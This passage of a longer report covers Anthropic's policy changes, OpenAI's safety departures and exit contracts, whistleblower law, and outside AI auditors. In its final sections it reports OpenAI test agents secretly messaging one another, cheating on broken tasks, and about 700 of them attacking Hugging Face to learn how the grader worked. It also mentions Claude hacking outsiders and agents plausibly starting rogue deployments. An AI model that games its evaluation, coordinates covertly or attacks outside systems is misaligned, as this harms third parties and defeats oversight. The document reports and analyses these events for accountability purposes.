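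Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's published ideas written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, answers that people treat a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. That is a fair point, because negotiators usually start from the text in front of them.

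Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wanted the government to be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, and from training them or using them internally. The critics had changed the company's public position within six weeks, which suggests that outside criticism can still influence Anthropic. It is unclear whether that criticism will change any law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

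### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its scaling policy and removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this among nine criticisms of the company that October. Others were its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a separate compliance document with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Calvin also criticized a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that explanation.

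In a long reply, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, called the spending ordinary business, and defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. His general strategy suggests why he would want this. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on, it would lose its place at the frontier, and he thinks its example would then have much less influence. Withdrawing the promise was also more honest if the company no longer expected to keep it.

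But a promise to pause is only useful if a company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Outsiders could have checked Anthropic's conduct against the old commitment. Under the new policy they depend more on the judgement of managers who own large stakes in the company.

Amodei also listed costly choices that he thought outweighed Calvin's examples, including strict filters that block help with biological weapons, a delayed release of the model Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Calvin's criticisms, doubts that any of these choices was a cynical scheme, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is therefore evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but weaker evidence than its length suggests.

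### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, even though it has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Its rivals are in the same race, but the signers single out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company.

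More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside leaders of groups that want to pause it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

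Rumman Chowdhury also signed. In 2023 she had attacked the motives of people who worry about extinction, but she has now signed alongside Nate Soares, who leads an institute focused on that risk. Anthropic has thus given the two camps in the Gebru–Hinton dispute a shared opponent. Signing the same paragraph doesn't reconcile them, since they may still disagree about what to do next.

| Charge | Support | Anthropic's answer or other evidence |
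|---|---|---|
| It warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it | Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic | He wants a legal speed limit on it, and says it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" |
| It weakened its safety pledges | It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause | Amodei says the company needed flexibility |
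| It lobbied for self-serving rules | It sought changes to SB 1047, and its draft federal bill would have overridden state laws | It backed SB 53, and Amodei now opposes broad limits on state laws |

The charge about the pledge is the best supported, because Anthropic agrees about what it changed and disputes only whether the change was justified. The lobbying charge leaves out the company's help with SB 53. The signers' fame helped the statement attract attention, but few of them have worked at Anthropic, the statement gave regulators no new documents, and the share sale went ahead. Some signers also had interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

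### What a six-week delay buys

Two months before the statement appeared, Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now, he wrote, "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.

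On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when competitors are so close. The announcement came twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement, but he had already moved in this direction in his September essay, so the signers cannot claim much of the credit.

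Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, put these measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

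| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
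| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, then use those improvements when pretraining starts. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new model. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. Even so, none of the measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

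The estimate also omits Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the engineers will do this. Investors did not treat the announcement as a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading. One morning's share price is poor evidence of long-term cost, but the rise makes the delay less convincing as a costly signal.

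Critics who want development to stop were scathing. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland was kinder and called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. Both disagree with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and that a full pause would be impractical and might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's better practices cannot make up for its part in the race.

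Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Since February, however, it has had no unilateral commitment that outsiders could use to determine when it must stop. The evaluators it has promised to admit could provide a partial check, as long as they are free to publish conclusions the founders dislike.

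## The OpenAI departures of 2024 and what they changed

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI on terms that both sides described politely. Many of the safety staff who left in 2024 gave no public reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract, and through his refusal outsiders learned in May of that year that these contracts forbade former employees to criticise the company.

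### Who left, and the reasons they gave

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and rehired him within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors who removed him. Sutskever and two other directors concerned about safety lost their board seats. He also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

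| Who left in 2024 | Month | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | February | None at first. He later told senators that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher and forecaster | April | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May | A new project that meant a great deal to him. He said he was confident in OpenAI |
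| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | May | Long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities |
| Carroll Wainwright, alignment researcher | June | His faith in the company's non-profit structure had waned |
| Suchir Balaji, AI researcher | August | He thought OpenAI's training methods broke copyright law and that chatbots did more harm than good |
| Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness | October | He wanted to publish more freely and to be independent of the industry |

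Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted him in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. An auditor could have checked this complaint against OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power, but only the company had the records.

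Brundage left on friendlier terms. His team had been preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post and that OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models. Brundage hesitated to accept because doing so might make him less independent, or make him seem less independent. But in the post he criticized OpenAI for placing tighter limits on what he could publish, and said that neither it nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

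In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". Separate decisions to leave by nearly half of such a small group would be strong evidence of a problem, but the count comes from one critic and includes both people who left in protest and people who had better offers. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams and were doing similar work.

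### How the exit contracts worked

OpenAI paid many employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. For many, the units were worth more than their salary, and they could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. A line in the papers they signed on joining, which few of them thought much about, required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested units, which they had already earned.

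In a general release, a departing employee usually gives up only legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the terms, as writing that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists" would break the agreement. In two cases that Vox examined, people had seven days to decide whether to sign before the company's documents expired, with what could be millions of dollars at stake.

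Brown & Williamson had used Jeffrey Wigand's health insurance in much the same way, but his contract bound only him. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreement. Outsiders who did not know about the clause could easily mistake a signer's silence for satisfaction. This makes Sutskever's expression of confidence in OpenAI hard to interpret, though he may have meant it.

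### How the terms fell

Kokotajlo did not mention the contract in his first posts about leaving. On 11 May 2024 he explained in an online comment that he had declined to sign it, which cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News organisations put the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

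Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was an unusually strong signal of sincerity, because he expected it to cost him most of what he owned. It also meant that one person could discuss the contract openly, and journalists could check his account against the document.

Vox published Piper's report on 17 May, and Piper says OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed. On 22 May Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman signed papers giving the company that handles OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over former employees' holdings. He was responsible for those terms even if he had not read them.

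Altman and other executives also faced questions from employees at a staff meeting on the day of the second Vox report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Everyone there owned or hoped to own the same kind of units, so the threat to former staff applied to them too. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. In a statement reported by NBC Los Angeles, it said it was "incredibly sorry" that it was only then changing the language.

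OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard contract and released most former employees from it. According to Quartz, the exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in some severance agreements, began removing them in June and said it would not enforce them in agreements already signed.

The memo came twelve days after Kokotajlo's comment. Few departing insiders have won anything so quickly. It helped that the clause was in writing, looked indefensible once people could read it, and angered current staff, and that OpenAI lost very little by dropping it. However, the company gave up the clause voluntarily, and no law then prevented another lab from writing a similar one.

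### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people asked AI companies for broader promises. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024) said that companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments. It added that current and former employees were in a position to tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them.

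The signers asked each company to accept four principles. First, the company would not forbid criticism about risk or punish critics by withholding money they had earned. Second, it would create an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should try it first.

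Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret would help a competitor copy the system. The minutes of a meeting where managers decided to shorten a safety test are also confidential, but they would not help a competitor build anything. Ordinary contracts protect both equally, and the signers wanted companies to treat them differently.

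Eleven signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signers, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous, including the four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened for employees in April and to a new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline partly met the request for an anonymous channel, but it belonged to the company that employees would be complaining about. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signers, answered that outsiders could not tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

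Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would see in the letter whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement. The letter encouraged this because its signers asked for permission to disclose dangers without describing any particular incident. Saunders was more specific when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Investigators with access to the company's systems could test that claim whether or not they believed AI might cause human extinction.

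### Why dangerous conduct falls outside whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. California's general law, for example, protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. These laws work well for fraud or illegal dumping, which lawmakers have already banned.

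Suppose an engineer in 2024 found that a new model gave useful help with making a biological weapon in one attempt out of 50, and her managers judged the risk acceptable and released it. No US statute set a limit on how often a model could do this, so she would have had no violation to report. She could have looked for another law that applied, as Haugen did when she told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Facebook had misled investors. But that works only if the company has said something false, and a lab can be open about accepting a large risk.

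In July 2024, former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's exit contracts broke federal rules protecting people who report to regulators. Five senators then wrote to Altman to ask whether he had removed the penalties from the contracts. The complaint concerned the contracts, which securities law covered, and did not address whether any model was safe.

Lawmakers could protect employees who report danger as well as those who report crime, but danger is a matter of judgement. Engineers often disagree about risk, and a law that protected every disagreement would make it hard for a company to keep legitimate secrets or dismiss anyone who leaked them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how serious the danger must be, how good the employee's reasons must be, and whom she may tell.

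### California's answer

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes those choices narrowly. It protects employees of frontier labs who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to be illegal. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

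| What the Right to Warn signers asked for | What SB 53 provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risk | Labs cannot use contracts to stop protected reports, or retaliate for them | Criticism in the press or online, and smaller risks |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person reporting, and brief directors every quarter | Any independent body |
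| A culture of open criticism | Labs must tell staff about their rights | Public debate |
| No retaliation for going public when other channels fail | Nothing | The whole request |

A protected report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a robotics engineer who sees an alarming test result does not qualify. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

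SB 53 also helps such people indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about whether they have. These commitments used to be voluntary, but a company that skips a test required by its framework may now be breaking state law, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports that to the authorities.

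It is harder to say how much credit the former employees deserve. AIWI counts SB 53 among the laws their case influenced. But SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had included whistleblower protections since February of that year, before Kokotajlo resigned. In August, he and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, to dispute OpenAI's objections. When Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, it contained the whistleblower provisions and a public computing project, and he added the safety frameworks later. The exit contracts had given him a real example of the problem, which probably helped the whistleblower provisions return after the veto.

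### Washington and Europe

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written to Altman about the contracts, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of illegal conduct and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. It would cover former employees and contractors, override contracts that forbid such reports, keep disputes out of private arbitration, and allow double back pay for retaliation. AIWI's 2026 account describes the bill as still moving through Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

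European rules come closer to meeting the request that labs tolerate public disclosures. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and former workers. It also protects people who go public because they reasonably believe the danger is imminent, or because regulators failed to act in time. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It still applies only to breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach.

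These protections are of limited use to OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco. An engineer can send information to the EU's AI Office, which opened a reporting channel in November 2025, but European employment law is unlikely to protect her from being fired.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

Former employees also tried to influence who controls OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed having a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) run the business. The non-profit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work.

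In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, had brought against the company. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Jacob Hilton, who had all signed the Right to Warn letter. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the letter's signers, also represented the group. They argued that the non-profit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used that control to recruit staff. This was a good use of inside knowledge, because the former employees could describe how managers had talked about OpenAI's public charter to employees who were choosing between job offers.

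OpenAI announced on 5 May that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials could have blocked the plan, so they had far more power than the twelve former employees. Musk, charities and other campaigners were also objecting. The former employees' brief came less than four weeks before the announcement and may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

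OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and held about 26 per cent of its shares. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and can stop the release of a model. But the restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits, and at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The former employees had helped to defend the non-profit's legal power over the company, but that power matters only if the foundation's directors are willing to use it against the business.

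### What happened to the safety teams

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. It has since closed or reorganised several other groups.

| Team | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024, after ten months | Some staff continued similar projects on other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024, when Brundage left | Staff moved to other teams |
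| Mission Alignment | Closed by February 2026, after about 16 months | All seven staff moved. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI denies it | Senior staff divide the work by subject |

Describing all of these groups as safety teams makes the pattern look more consistent than it was. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment existed to promote the company's aim of benefiting humanity, and was not a substitute for Superalignment's technical research. A team's work may also continue after the team is closed. Still, a team with a name, a leader and a budget can object to a decision more easily than the same people scattered across the company.

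Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety at OpenAI in the July 2026 reorganisation, when Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo. He explained, according to WIRED, that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened its release cycles. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Chen hoped to involve safety staff earlier, but critics feared that a safety team under a research manager would have less power to delay a product.

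OpenAI's Preparedness team measured whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, the company answered that it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the newspaper and the company agree on this division of work but disagree on whether what remains is still a team. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to study self-improving AI.

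Shortly afterwards, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The company could therefore still restrain itself after the reorganisation. It has not said who made the decision, and it is unknown whether a separate Preparedness team would have acted sooner.

### Protests and ordinary exits in 2026

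Twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count reported by TNW. Such totals are a poor measure of concern about safety. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, stepped down because of illness, and others left as the company replaced managers before its IPO. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the wider turnover mainly to business strategy.

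The safety and ethics staff who left that summer are harder to classify. Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal all left within about two months, and none is known to have done so in protest. They may have had private objections, and OpenAI lost experienced people whatever their motives, but their exits alone are weak evidence about how the company treats risk.

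Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March, citing "principle" and objecting to how the company had handled an agreement with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major products, resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken".

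Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises Robinson's argument. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Like Parnas's case against missile-defence software, this argument can be checked against public facts, in this case the company's record, including the escape of its models to Hugging Face. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures, which is consistent with Robinson's account.

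At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Korbak said that his job included talking to METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but that managers had objected to how he did it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring, and that he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

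Outsiders cannot decide who is right without knowing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. But SB 53's special protection would not have covered the three for telling METR, even if they had feared a catastrophe, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The Right to Warn signers had asked for a channel to an independent organisation for this kind of case.

The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, and an anonymous survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence. If the researchers are right, it has become harder for current staff to object, even though OpenAI now has a rule against silencing people who leave.

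### Where the leavers had most effect

The change in OpenAI's contracts is the former employees' clearest achievement, because each step from Kokotajlo's comment to the company's memo is on record. They also had some influence on the law by supplying a vivid example in support of protections that legislators had already drafted. They may have helped keep the non-profit in control, alongside officials who had the power to insist on it.

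No similar evidence links the resignations to decisions about particular models. OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources cited by Meyer. Two years later, Chen described even faster training and shorter release cycles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit a lot of traditional AI safety work. His remark does not suggest that the resignations had changed his mind.

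Executives can rewrite a contract in a week, and outsiders can check whether they did. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a model needs another month of testing, because the answer depends on confidential results that change from day to day. Leike had argued inside OpenAI for more work on security and monitoring. After he resigned, he could tell the public that the company had neglected both, but he could no longer see the test results or push for more testing from inside.

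## Oversight organisations founded by former OpenAI staff

Jan Leike lost access to OpenAI's test results when he resigned. Some of his former colleagues have founded organisations to examine AI companies from outside. METR persuades labs to give it access, and AVERI works out what auditors should be allowed to see. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts without special access.

### Christiano, Barnes and METR

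Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop a now standard way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 without a public quarrel and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for ways to tell whether a model might threaten its makers, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built a team at ARC to test what models could do.

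In early 2023 OpenAI let Barnes's team test GPT-4 before its release. The team found that the model was poor at copying itself, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown without human help. But the team could not retrain the model for these tasks and never saw the final version. At the end of that year the team became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

METR's access has grown since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and shared unpublished information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. It published this conclusion before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The study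 shows that labs sometimes give access to an evaluator that reaches unwelcome conclusions.

METR takes no money from frontier labs, though it accepts free use of their models for its research. In 2024 it won about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Its founders' years at OpenAI helped them decide what to ask labs for. For example, an outsider might test only the models a company sells, while a former employee knows that staff may already be using stronger ones.

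Christiano later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models, but those agreements were voluntary too. Government evaluators can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, the government's current AI safety centre, were asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent.

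In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which can block model releases. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His polite exit five years earlier probably made it easier for OpenAI to invite him back. He now has more formal power over OpenAI's releases than most of its employees, which does not fit Hirschman's model, where exit ends a member's influence.

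### Brundage and AVERI

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that designs and promotes AI audits. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from judging their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards.

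The second half of that definition draws on what Brundage learned inside a lab. In a podcast interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), he argues that auditors should examine whole organisations as well as individual models. A model could pass every test an auditor runs even if the company had given its testers too little time, ignored their warnings or left the model's weights easy to steal, because none of these failures would show in the model's answers.

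AVERI and its co-authors have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit can establish. The first resembles today's outside testing, with limited access. The fourth would be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty, so it would have to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target meant to pay 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Like METR, it accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). However, some employees of AI companies have donated. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, The Decoder reports. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance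 for AI systems and could gain business if audits became normal.

Brundage hopes that insurers and large customers will demand audits even if governments do not. An insurer could charge an unaudited lab more, as it does for a building without fire alarms. Such demands would give auditors some leverage, but only over companies that need the insurance or the customers.

### What happened at Hugging Face

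In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models, to learn how the test's automatic marker worked, in case it read the records of their work and disqualified them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

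OpenAI asked METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. On 26 August they published a 91-page report and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

### Six days on site

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their own working conditions in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It asked them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August, after they pointed out gaps in their data.

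At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent thought and did), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not use this sample to estimate what share of agents attacked, because it left out many that didn't. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. From these the investigators estimated that more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board had joined the attack. They also discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

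To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good test of completeness because they ran it themselves and did not have to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

The agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July.

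| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions they had | How training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it |
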